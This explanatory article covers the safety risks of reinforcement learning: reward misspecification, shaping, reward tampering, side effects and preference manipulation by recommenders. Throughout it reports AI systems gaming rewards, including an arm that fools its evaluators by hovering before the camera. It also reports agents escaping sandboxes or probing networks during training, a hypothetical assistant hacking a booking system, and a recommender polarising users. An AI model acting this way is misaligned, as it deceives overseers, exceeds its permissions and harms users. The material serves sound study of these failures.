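# Deploying reinforcement-learning systems in the real world: the safety risks, and when developers should consult AI safety researchers

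## What counts as deploying a reinforcement-learning system, and where does the advice to consult come from?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total score. Researchers first made RL famous with programs that play board games and video games, and they have used it to teach robot arms to handle objects. It now also shapes language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a blog post published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes RL as the primary method for aligning these models with human preferences. Advice about deploying RL systems therefore concerns many more developers than it did when games and robots were the main examples.

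### The basic terms

A standard teaching example is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's control program is the *agent*. Everything outside the program, including the robot's motors and battery, is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, which in the simplest version is whether the battery is high or low. It then picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or return to the charger. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. The designers might set it at 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and a person has to rescue the robot. The formula, program or learned model that produces these numbers is the *reward function*. Training yields a *policy*, the rule for choosing an action in each state. A sensible policy might be to search while the battery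 is high and recharge when it is low.

The agent learns to maximise the total reward over time, which can mean passing up a reward now for the sake of later ones. The usual measure of that total is the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁ (summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …)

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The designers choose the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. If γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even for a machine that runs indefinitely, provided the individual rewards stay within bounds. The choice of γ also affects behaviour. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 by fetching a nearby can, but doing so will flatten its battery ten steps from now and incur a penalty of 3 for being rescued. With γ at 0.9, the discounted penalty is 3 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.16, which is more than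 the reward for the can, so other things being equal the robot does better to leave it. The penalty shrinks to about 0.006 if γ is 0.5, and the highest-scoring policy is then to take the can and strand the robot.

A reward measures how good the chosen action was but gives no information about the actions the agent passed over. The agent therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look inferior. An agent that always repeats its best guess so far can settle on a poor action and never discover a better one. Exploration is harmless in a simulated office, but in a real office it means that a robot does things nobody planned.

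The can robot's designers want a tidy office, which is their *intended objective*, but the reward function only counts cans. A robot would score very well if it took half-full cans from people's desks, or tipped over the recycling bin and gathered the same cans again. Any mismatch between the task definition and the intended objective is a *misspecification*, whether the cause is a badly chosen bonus or a wrong assumption about the surroundings. Earning high reward by exploiting a misspecification is *reward hacking*, which many researchers call *specification gaming*.

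### Three forms of deployment

For a system that learns by acting, the day its actions first affect people, equipment or networks outside a closed simulator matters more than the launch day that "deployment" usually suggests. When those effects begin depends on where the system learns.

In the most familiar arrangement, developers train a policy in a simulator, stop training, and release the fixed policy. *CSLE* (2026) follows this pattern in its platform for training agents to manage the security of computer networks. Developers start with a configuration file describing the network where the policy will eventually run, and the platform uses the file to build a working copy of that network, called a digital twin. The developers then run attack scenarios on the copy and use the resulting measurements to train the policy. If the agent tries a destructive defence during this process, it damages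 only the copy. Here "before deployment" has its ordinary meaning of any time before the policy moves onto the real network.

Other developers keep training the model after release on data from real use, which is called *online learning*. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor releases a version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from their sessions. It converts the users' responses into rewards, uses these to adjust the model, and tests the new version for any significant loss of quality. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

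A simulated coding environment reproduces a computer well but its user badly, so the company trains on real users to remove that source of error. Jackson and colleagues report modest gains: the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But online learning has no single moment that counts as "before deployment". The company could replace a version four times within a day of a reviewer approving it. The rule that turns users' behaviour into reward and the tests that every version must pass last longer, and a reviewer can examine both before the cycle starts.

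Training can also affect real networks or machines long before anything is released. A robot arm practising on a physical workbench can damage the bench, or injure a person standing next to it, on its first day of training. Language-model agents, which run commands and browse websites, raise the same problem less visibly. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, makes this an absolute rule for agents that act on websites. RL training runs against a copy of the site or a mock version of the systems behind it, and a final rehearsal uses a dry-run mode that carries out no irreversible action. Only the finished product touches the live site, with limits on its scope and speed and a person's approval for risky steps. The rule is needed because an agent learns by trying things, including submit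 and delete buttons, and on a live site it could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m."

Developers do not always follow the rule in practice. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks during training, reports that several open-source projects for RL on programming tasks use no sandbox. Developers who do use one sometimes deliberately relax its access limits so that the agent's tools will work. The study also notes that the risks it examines typically appear only under particular conditions, so they may never occur in many training runs.

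Some reinforcement-learning systems have acted on real networks while still in training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one such case, involving ROME, a language-model agent built largely for programming work. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network rule, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The task prompts contained no instructions to do this. The first warning came from the firewall rather than from the training curves, the graphs developers watch to see whether learning is on track. If deployment means launch, ROME had not yet been deployed when this happened.

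Tests before launch can also count as deployment. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected its Claude models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released versions.

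OpenAI had a similar failure the same month. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that a model the company was training and evaluating had got out of its sandbox and onto the internet on 20 September. Barely a month earlier, OpenAI had announced improvements to the security and monitoring of its sandboxes. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

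For systems like these, a safety check in the week before launch comes too late for part of the risk. The system's actions can have real consequences as soon as training or testing can reach a real network or machine, whether or not the developers meant to allow it, so "before deployment" has to mean before that point.

### The advice of 2020

The recommendation to talk to safety researchers, who study how AI systems come to act against their designers' intent, grew out of reactions to a blog post on the website of DeepMind, Google's sister company for AI research. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected around 60 examples of reward hacking, wrote the post, *Specification gaming* (2020), to explain it. In one example, a robot arm was meant to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the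 red block upside down instead of stacking it.

For Krakovna and colleagues, whether that counts as a failure depends on what the experimenter is trying to do. Someone developing learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can find a way to get high reward. On the Atari video games that researchers use as a benchmark, an agent that wins through a loophole still shows that it can, and they called reward hacking "a good sign" in this setting. But a loophole is a problem for someone who wants a stack of Lego blocks. The nine researchers attributed this problem to the task specification, not the algorithm. Their diagram had one branch for the design of RL algorithms, where specification gaming is "valid", and another for the design of rewards, where it is "problematic". An agent needs both to achieve the intended outcome. A second version of the diagram added a branch for preventing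 *reward tampering*, in which an agent raises its reward by changing the process that produces it.

Victoria Krakovna, the post's lead author, asked for feedback on it at the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU), a meeting whose participants set the programme. The pandemic had forced the meeting online, and *I am excited to announce Web-TAISU! May 13-17, 2020* (2020) gives dates about three weeks after DeepMind published the post. Krakovna explained that she and her co-authors had wanted a framing that would make sense to both RL researchers and safety researchers.

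Koen Holtman, who counted himself among the safety researchers, replied that the post worked as a call to action for them but not for algorithm designers. It gave safety researchers two open problems, reward design and avoiding reward tampering, while algorithm designers got an arrow from their field to a label calling specification gaming valid. Holtman wrote that if he were an algorithm designer, he would conclude that he had nothing to contribute within his own expertise, and he asked whether the post was meant to convey that.

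Holtman's complaint fits the diagram better than the text around it. Krakovna and her co-authors had also written that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, which gives algorithm designers a reason to care about how people specify tasks. But Holtman was right that this doesn't give them anything to do about it.

The discussion at the unconference produced one answer, which Holtman later added to his comment. He wrote that algorithm designers planning to deploy an RL-based system in the real world would do well to talk first to some AI safety people about the risks of specification gaming. This advice covers any RL system intended for real use, however simple, and places the conversation at the planning stage, but it is limited to specification gaming. Holtman did not specify which safety people to approach, what they should look at, or what a developer should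 do if they object. This may be partly because the original meeting had left governance off its agenda.

Krakovna offered a different version. She suggested that, for now, RL researchers should be aware that designing an agent to do what people intend is a larger task than designing its algorithm, that this task includes hard unsolved problems, and that sufficiently advanced agents will need general solutions rather than case-by-case patches. In the longer term, if researchers were in a position to deploy an advanced AI system, she thought they should look for general solutions and could consult the safety literature, the safety community or both to find them.

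Under Holtman's version of the advice, a firm about to put the can-collecting robot into an office should first ask someone about the robot's reward function. Under Krakovna's, the firm has little reason to ask, and reading might be enough even for the builder of an advanced system. She did not define "advanced", but most definitions would cover companies that train language-model agents with RL today, so for them the two versions largely agree. The difference still matters to makers of simpler systems, such as a traffic-light controller or a warehouse robot.

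Neither of them pointed to a case where such a conversation had prevented a failure. The advice was a sensible-sounding suggestion from a small group of people, most of whom already worried about AI safety. Whether developers should follow it depends first on how serious the risk from reward hacking is once a system acts in the real world. It also depends on whether consulting safety researchers reduces that risk, and how early developers would have to consult them for it to help.

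## How does a reward function come to reward the wrong thing?

A reward function can go wrong long before the agent interacts with a real person or machine, often because designers tried to help the agent learn. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 1 for a finished stack of blocks and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moves mostly at random and almost never finishes a stack, so nearly all its attempts score 0 and give it nothing to learn from. Designers usually add smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as touching or lifting a block, which is called *reward shaping*.

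### Rewards for steps along the way

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used shaping to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the mistake with a row of positions and a goal at the far end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designers add 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of 1, and an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

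OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

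A better learning algorithm would not have helped, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a target earns 1 and the circling boat hits one after every five steps, forever. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives after five full steps counts for 0.99⁵ of its face value, the next for 0.99¹⁰, and so on:

0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + … = 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4

Suppose also that finishing the race earns 20 and takes 60 steps. Finishing is then worth 20 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 10.9, which is less than circling, so a boat that maximises its reward will circle instead of finishing. Changing γ doesn't help, because with these numbers finishing is always worth less than two-thirds as much as circling. The designers would have to raise the reward for finishing above about 35 to make it worth more than circling.

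Some intermediate rewards are harmless, however. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that designers can safely add a reward F of this form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Φ (phi), the *potential*, is any function that gives each state a number, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses that gain when it falls back. In Klassen's row of positions, the potential could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so going forward and back gives a total of −2, the same as before anybody added a bonus.

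The proof for the discounted case takes one line. Over a whole run, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the one in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the one in the third, and so on. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent can't change. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If γ is exactly 1, the proof holds only if every run eventually ends, with a potential of 0 in the final state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can make a worse policy score highest in some environment.

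For the boat, shaping with a potential that measures progress along the course would not reward circling. If the lagoon has a potential of 10 and a lap takes 15 steps, each lap earns (0.99¹⁵ − 1) × 10, or about −1.4, from the shaping. But the theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the original score rewards hitting targets and not progress, the best policy is still to circle.

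The theorem has been available since 1999, but designers often ignore it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars and found shaping in at least 13. The papers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

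Part of the reason may be that the safe form does not make learning much faster than ordinary shaping does. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed on a humanoid robot. However, learning was much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based terms, which helps designers who set those sizes by guesswork.

### Missing criteria and badly chosen weights

Designers can also forget to specify something they want. Krakovna and colleagues' robot arm, which flipped the red Lego block instead of stacking it, had a reward that left out most of what stacking means. Krakovna later explained that the arm got a fixed bonus for grasping the block with its bottom face more than 3 centimetres up, and turning the block over was enough to earn it. Placing the red block upside down on the blue one would have taken more work for the same bonus. A fuller description of stacking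 would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

A criterion that designers leave out of a reward function has no effect on the reward. If a self-driving car's reward measures progress but not passenger comfort, violent acceleration doesn't lower it. Designers also have to find a way to measure the criteria they include, and that measure can be wrong too. Knox and colleagues tried measuring progress as the fraction of the route that the car completes. They then compared a taxi that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50%, but most passengers would much rather have the second.

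*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical study, found that natural-looking simplifications of a reward often fail to rule out reward hacking, even when they keep the important parts. It also found that a stand-in for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise.

The criteria also need weights, since the agent maximises a single number. Knox and colleagues checked the weights in the driving papers by comparing a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine papers gave enough detail to work out both totals, and in seven of them the trip with the crash scored higher.

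In one of these seven papers, the reward function gives a car 4.9 points for every tenth of a second it drives straight at 5 metres per second, and subtracts 10 points for a collision. The car can therefore make up the points lost in a crash with about a fifth of a second of driving at that speed.

A reward function can pass this check and still allow far too much risk, so Knox and colleagues added a test based on *indifference points*. The idea is to find the probability of success, p, at which a risky drive scores exactly as well as staying parked:

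G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose the total reward is 100 for a successful trip, −10 for a crash, and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/110, or about 9%. A system that maximises expected reward will therefore drive rather than park even when the chance of a crash is up to about 91%. A designer who would accept only one crash in a million trips needs a far larger penalty. The 999,999 successful trips earn almost 100 million points, so the penalty for the one crash has to be about 100 million.

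To compare the driving papers with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into a distance per collision:

distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction gives the number of successful trips per crash, including 0.5 because the crash happens halfway through a trip. For the invented reward above, it is 0.6 trips per crash. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would reward a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The comparison also rests on rough estimates of trip lengths and of how often drunk teenagers crash, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

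Designers have a reasonable argument for using small crash penalties during training. A beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is 100 million points, the agent may correctly conclude that it should never move, so it gets no practice and never improves. Knox and colleagues accepted that this can happen but thought it a poor reason to write a lenient reward function. Designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In either case, the reward function that describes the task would contain the true penalty.

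They also suggested expressing every criterion in money so that designers wouldn't have to invent weights, though they knew of no one who had used such a scale as the objective for a self-driving car. Governments already put a price on small risks of death. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### Rewards learned from people's judgements

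If good behaviour is so hard to write down, designers can ask people to recognise it instead. In the usual method, people watch two short recordings of the agent, A and B, and choose the better one. A program called a *reward model* then learns to predict their choices:

probability that people choose A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the total reward the model assigns to recording A. If A's total is 2 points higher than recording B's, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match people's actual choices, and the agent then learns to maximise the reward the model assigns.

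Dragan (2024) described this shift from writing rewards to learning them in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on safety at Google DeepMind. When she worked at the self-driving company Waymo, she had worried about how to define a comfortable ride, or when a car may cross a double line. Learning the reward avoids writing such definitions, but in her view it has not solved the problem.

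One reason is that people can only judge what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object while people evaluated its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into approving. The reward model learned their preferences correctly, but those preferences were based on a misleading view. Dragan gave a hypothetical example in which a user asks an AI assistant for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and gives a thumbs up, which trains the reward model to score such behavior highly. She also cited research in which training on human feedback made a system look better to its evaluators while its actual performance got worse.

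Even accurate judgements do not guarantee a good reward model. People judge recordings of the agent's early behaviour, and the model learns to score that kind of behaviour. The agent then searches for whatever scores highest, which may be something nobody has judged. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically that a reward model can make few errors on its own data and still produce a policy that does far worse than the best one available. Making the expected error small enough does limit the damage, but a designer can't assume that a low error rate is low enough.

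A more recent hope is that language models have already learned what people want, so designers could use that knowledge directly. Dragan once worried that a cleaning robot would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it had not learned that anyone valued it. By 2024, Google's Gemini could predict that the owner would probably want to keep it. But an agent in training pursues its reward, and being able to predict people's disapproval doesn't change that reward unless the designers find a way to include it. Asking the model to evaluate its own behaviour seemed promising to Dragan, although models at the time sometimes gave the opposite answer to a moral question when she asked for only a yes or no instead of an explanation.

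### How designers choose rewards in practice

A few hours of simple arithmetic would have exposed most of the errors in the driving papers. The way designers work helps explain why they were missed. All eight authors who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward function had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Readers could not have checked the reward in nine of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, because those papers did not fully specify the task, which includes the reward function, the discount rate, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

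Trial and error catches spectacular failures, which may be why the driving papers contained no equivalent of the circling boat. It is much worse at catching rare failures, because a designer who watches a few hundred simulated trips will almost certainly not see a crash that happens once in a million trips.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function for an agent that moves around a small grid. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function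 consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task, meaning that for at least some positions of the food and water, the policy with the highest reward did not keep the agent fed. One participant gave a reward of 1 for the best state (neither hungry nor thirsty), −1 for the worst (both), and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this seemingly sensible ranking, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. If the agent sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 at every step until it gets back.

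Booth and colleagues found this way of thinking in 83% of participants, who judged how good each situation was by itself. But an RL agent adds up rewards over time, so a mildly pleasant situation that lasts forever can be worth more than a very good one that takes effort to reach. The boat in its lagoon exploits the same mistake. Almost all participants (97%) also added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

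The study also tested whether a reward function that works with one learning method works with another. The researchers tried 5,196 reward functions on the same task and ranked them by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor, γ, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order). Among the 22 participants for whom the comparison made sense, 68% had tried and discarded a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than their final choice. A team that has tuned a reward by trial and error may therefore need to check it again whenever the team changes its algorithm.

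The participants were mostly students, and some counted as experts because they had passed a course that covered RL in depth. An experienced team with months to work would probably do better than they did in an hour. But real tasks have many more than four numbers to get right.

### Tools for checking a reward function

Recent research has tried to give designers something better than watching agents and guessing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which needs no training run. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of possible outcomes, the reward function ranks the same outcomes by their totals, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

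(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal. In their example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A drive with a 10% chance of a crash then averages 4, which puts it above staying parked. A sensible person would put it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

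That example also shows a weakness of the score, which gives every pair equal weight even though the one pair in the wrong order is the one where a mistake could kill somebody. A designer would have to look at which pairs disagree as well as how many.

The coefficient seems to help. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided and at least 93% of the time with the coefficient. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained with the weights of those who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. With five or six people in each group, the size of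 that difference is very uncertain. The work also remained slow, with participants adjusting their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

Other researchers have language models do the trial and error. A model writes several reward functions as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices within them, of which only four clearly helped. Rewards produced this way often beat human-written ones on benchmarks, so two of the study's authors also watched recordings of the high-scoring policies and rated whether they did what a person would want.

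Some policies score well while behaving in ways no designer would accept. Nine policies for a simulated humanoid robot earned at least 75% of the reference reward, which comes with the benchmark, for tasks such as walking and crawling. Raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well, so the reference reward was at fault, not just the learning. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it pressed on the simulated patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

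A person watching the recording would struggle to see that force, and so would a program that judges from images. The raters' opinions of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark closely for simple manipulation (correlation 0.78) but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36). Human inspection was still useful because it revealed that some camera views hid the outcome the automated judge was supposed to assess, and the researchers had to produce those recordings again.

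## What new risks appear outside the simulator?

The simulated robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons injured nobody because the patient was simulated too. Developers use simulators so that a badly specified system can fail thousands of times and waste only computing time. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. A policy that passes every simulated test can still do harm when it encounters something they left out, such as a faulty sensor, a laptop on the edge of a desk or a user whose tastes change.

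### What a simulator leaves out

Krakovna and colleagues described a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. Real floors have no such bugs, but the researchers traced the failure to a false assumption about the environment, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. They gave the example of a system that optimises road traffic, whose designers may assume, perhaps without ever having thought about it, that the traffic-routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities. A clever enough agent could discover one.

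Suppose a city uses roadside detectors to measure delays and rewards the system for keeping them short. One model of detector restarts if the nearby lights change three times within a second, and it reports a delay of zero until it is running again. The simulated detectors never restart, so rapid changes earn no extra reward in the simulator. On real streets they earn a high reward, and a system that keeps learning after release can discover them by chance and repeat them. More simulated testing would not reveal the fault, because the simulator and the reward function both assume that the detectors report delays correctly.

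A system that corrupts its own measurements in this way is engaging in reward tampering. In a closed simulator, the agent's actions normally cannot reach the process that produces the reward. Outside, that process consists of a file on a computer, a sensor on a pole or a preference in somebody's head, and the agent's actions may affect any of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, summarise the problem by writing the reward as R(s; θ). Here s is the state of the world, and θ (theta) stands for the settings that determine how the reward function scores that state. The designers intend one particular setting, θ*, but at step t the agent collects

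R(sₜ; θₜ) rather than R(sₜ; θ*)

An agent whose actions can change the reward parameters θ can raise its reward either by improving the state of the world or by altering the reward function. Even a reward function that perfectly captures the intended objective is therefore open to tampering. One proposed remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. A plan to rewrite that function then gains nothing, because the current version still scores the result.

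An agent can also do damage without tampering with its reward. Suppose the office robot can reach a can in ten steps by going around a desk, or in seven by driving over a laptop cable and pulling the laptop to the floor. With γ at 0.99, the can is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, by the long route and 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, by the short one. Because the reward function does not include a penalty for breaking the laptop, the difference of 0.03 is enough to make the robot prefer the short route. Researchers call such damage a *side effect*. Designers could add a penalty for breaking laptops, but a real office contains thousands of other things people want kept intact, while a simulated one may contain only desks and cans.

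A more general approach is to penalise the robot for any difference it makes to the world beyond its task. The designers then have to choose a baseline for measuring the difference. If they compare the office with how it looked in the morning, the robot gets more reward by undoing whatever the staff have changed since. They could instead compare it with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but that is hard to predict in a place full of people.

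Conditions can also differ between training and use, which researchers call *distribution shift*. Imagine that the floor is dry in every simulated run. Driving fast collects 10 cans' worth of reward a day and driving slowly collects 6, so the robot learns to drive fast. On a wet floor the fast robot skids into things and scores −20, while the slow one still scores 5. *Robust* RL tries to prepare for this. As Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the designers specify a set 𝒫 of ways the environment might behave and look for the policy with the best worst case:

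maximise over policies π: the minimum, over all P in 𝒫, of the expected return of π under P

With both dry and wet floors in the set, the worst case is −20 for the fast policy and 5 for the slow one, so the slow policy is better by that measure. But if the floor is wet one day in twenty, the fast policy has the higher average, 8.5 against 5.95. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in the set, so if the designers included wet floors but not glass doors, it doesn't cover glass doors.

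### When users are part of the environment

Simulators are especially poor at representing people, who react to a system and may change because of it. Consider a news app that recommends one article at a time and earns a reward when the user reads it. Serving the user's present taste pays 0.6 a step on average. The app could instead push a different taste, which pays only 0.2 for the first three steps. After that the user has acquired the new taste, which is easier to satisfy, and each step pays 0.9. Over n steps, for n of at least 3, the totals are

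serving the present taste: 0.6n
pushing the new taste: 3 × 0.2 + 0.9(n − 3) = 0.9n − 2.1

The two are equal at seven steps, with a total of 4.2 each. Beyond that the push gives a higher total, and after 30 steps it reaches 24.9, compared with 18. A discount rate has a similar effect to a limit on the number of steps. If the app runs indefinitely, the push gives more reward whenever γ is above about 0.83, and designers commonly set γ much higher than that. The system can learn to change people's tastes by trying enough sequences of articles to find that some give more reward in the long run. Nobody has to program it to do this, or even realise that it can.

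Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They considered a person with two possible sets of preferences and an action that permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the best average reward per step after the switch is higher than the best available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. The example above meets this condition because 0.9 is greater than 0.6. The initial loss of reward affects only how long the horizon has to be.

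In their own, harsher example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rewards each later one with 100 points. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Shortening the horizon removes this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues showed that it can create others. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click ignores this loss of trust, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

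Clicks measure what users want when they click, including any wants the system has given them. Designers could also score everything by the user's initial preferences, which resembles the remedy of judging plans by the current reward function. But people have good reasons to change their minds. If the system first measured Bob's preferences after he became a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one.

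Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives in their 2024 paper and found a flaw in each. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. The researchers concluded that there may be no straightforward answer, though they noted that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

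### Experiments with recommender systems

These arguments establish an incentive, but a real learning algorithm might still fail to find the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a simulated recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. One of their five simulated users, the "strong left" user, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Some studies of social media have found that articles from the opposing side make people more attached to their own, and the simulation included this effect. Each right-wing article shown to a left-leaning user therefore raised the chance of a click on later left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75%.

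The trained recommender learned to exploit this effect. With left- and right-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, which earned few clicks but polarised the user. In the second half it recommended articles from the user's own side, which earned more clicks. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, centrist articles throughout. It used the same strategy on users who had not been part of the training.

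A much simpler program earned about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that, at least in this small simulation, a developer could have avoided the problem while losing few clicks.

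The study also explains why remedies for reward tampering don't transfer easily to people. Designers can lock a file, but they can't stop recommendations from affecting users. Krakovna and colleagues had treated users' preferences as a place where the objective is stored, so nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach would be reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead treat the user as part of the environment. The reward function in their recommender is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the system changes the user without ever altering that rule.

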